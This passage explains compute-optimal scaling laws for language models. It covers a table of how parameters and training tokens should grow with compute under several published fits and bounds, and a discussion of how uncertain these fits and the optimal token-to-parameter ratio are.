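With the extra exponent in the Skaling law, the best split still satisfies αA/P^α = βB/D^β, because raising a positive quantity to a positive power and adding a constant leaves its minimum in the same place. But A, B, α and β take different values when k is free, which changes the recommended split.

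The table shows how much the parameters and the tokens should grow when the compute budget grows a hundredfold, ignoring logarithms.

| Formula | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 | 3.5 |
| Skaling law, Farseer grid | 13 | 8 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 11 | 9 |
| Jeon and Van Roy's bound | 10 | 10 |
| Skaling law, Meta's grid | 8 | 12 |
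| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | 8 | 12 |
| Barron's bound | 5 | 22 |

Apart from Kaplan's formula, the fits to language models have network size and training data growing at nearly the same rate, and the split from Barron's bound is well outside their range. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for all training lengths, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

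Small differences in the growth rates have a large effect over a long extrapolation. For the Farseer grid, at a budget about ten times beyond the data, the additive law gives an optimal ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter. The Skaling law and estimates made directly from the measured slopes give 20 to 40. The direction of the trend also depends on the grid. As compute grows, the optimal ratio under the Skaling law falls on the Farseer grid and rises on Meta's.

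Even with the additive formula fixed, the data may not determine the answer. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for parameter values that fitted them at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, equally good fits gave predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of the difference came from imperfect optimisation, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. But in a synthetic example, the predictions of two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed 75-fold.

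The best ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that their corrected fit is consistent with a ratio of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10^26 operations or more.
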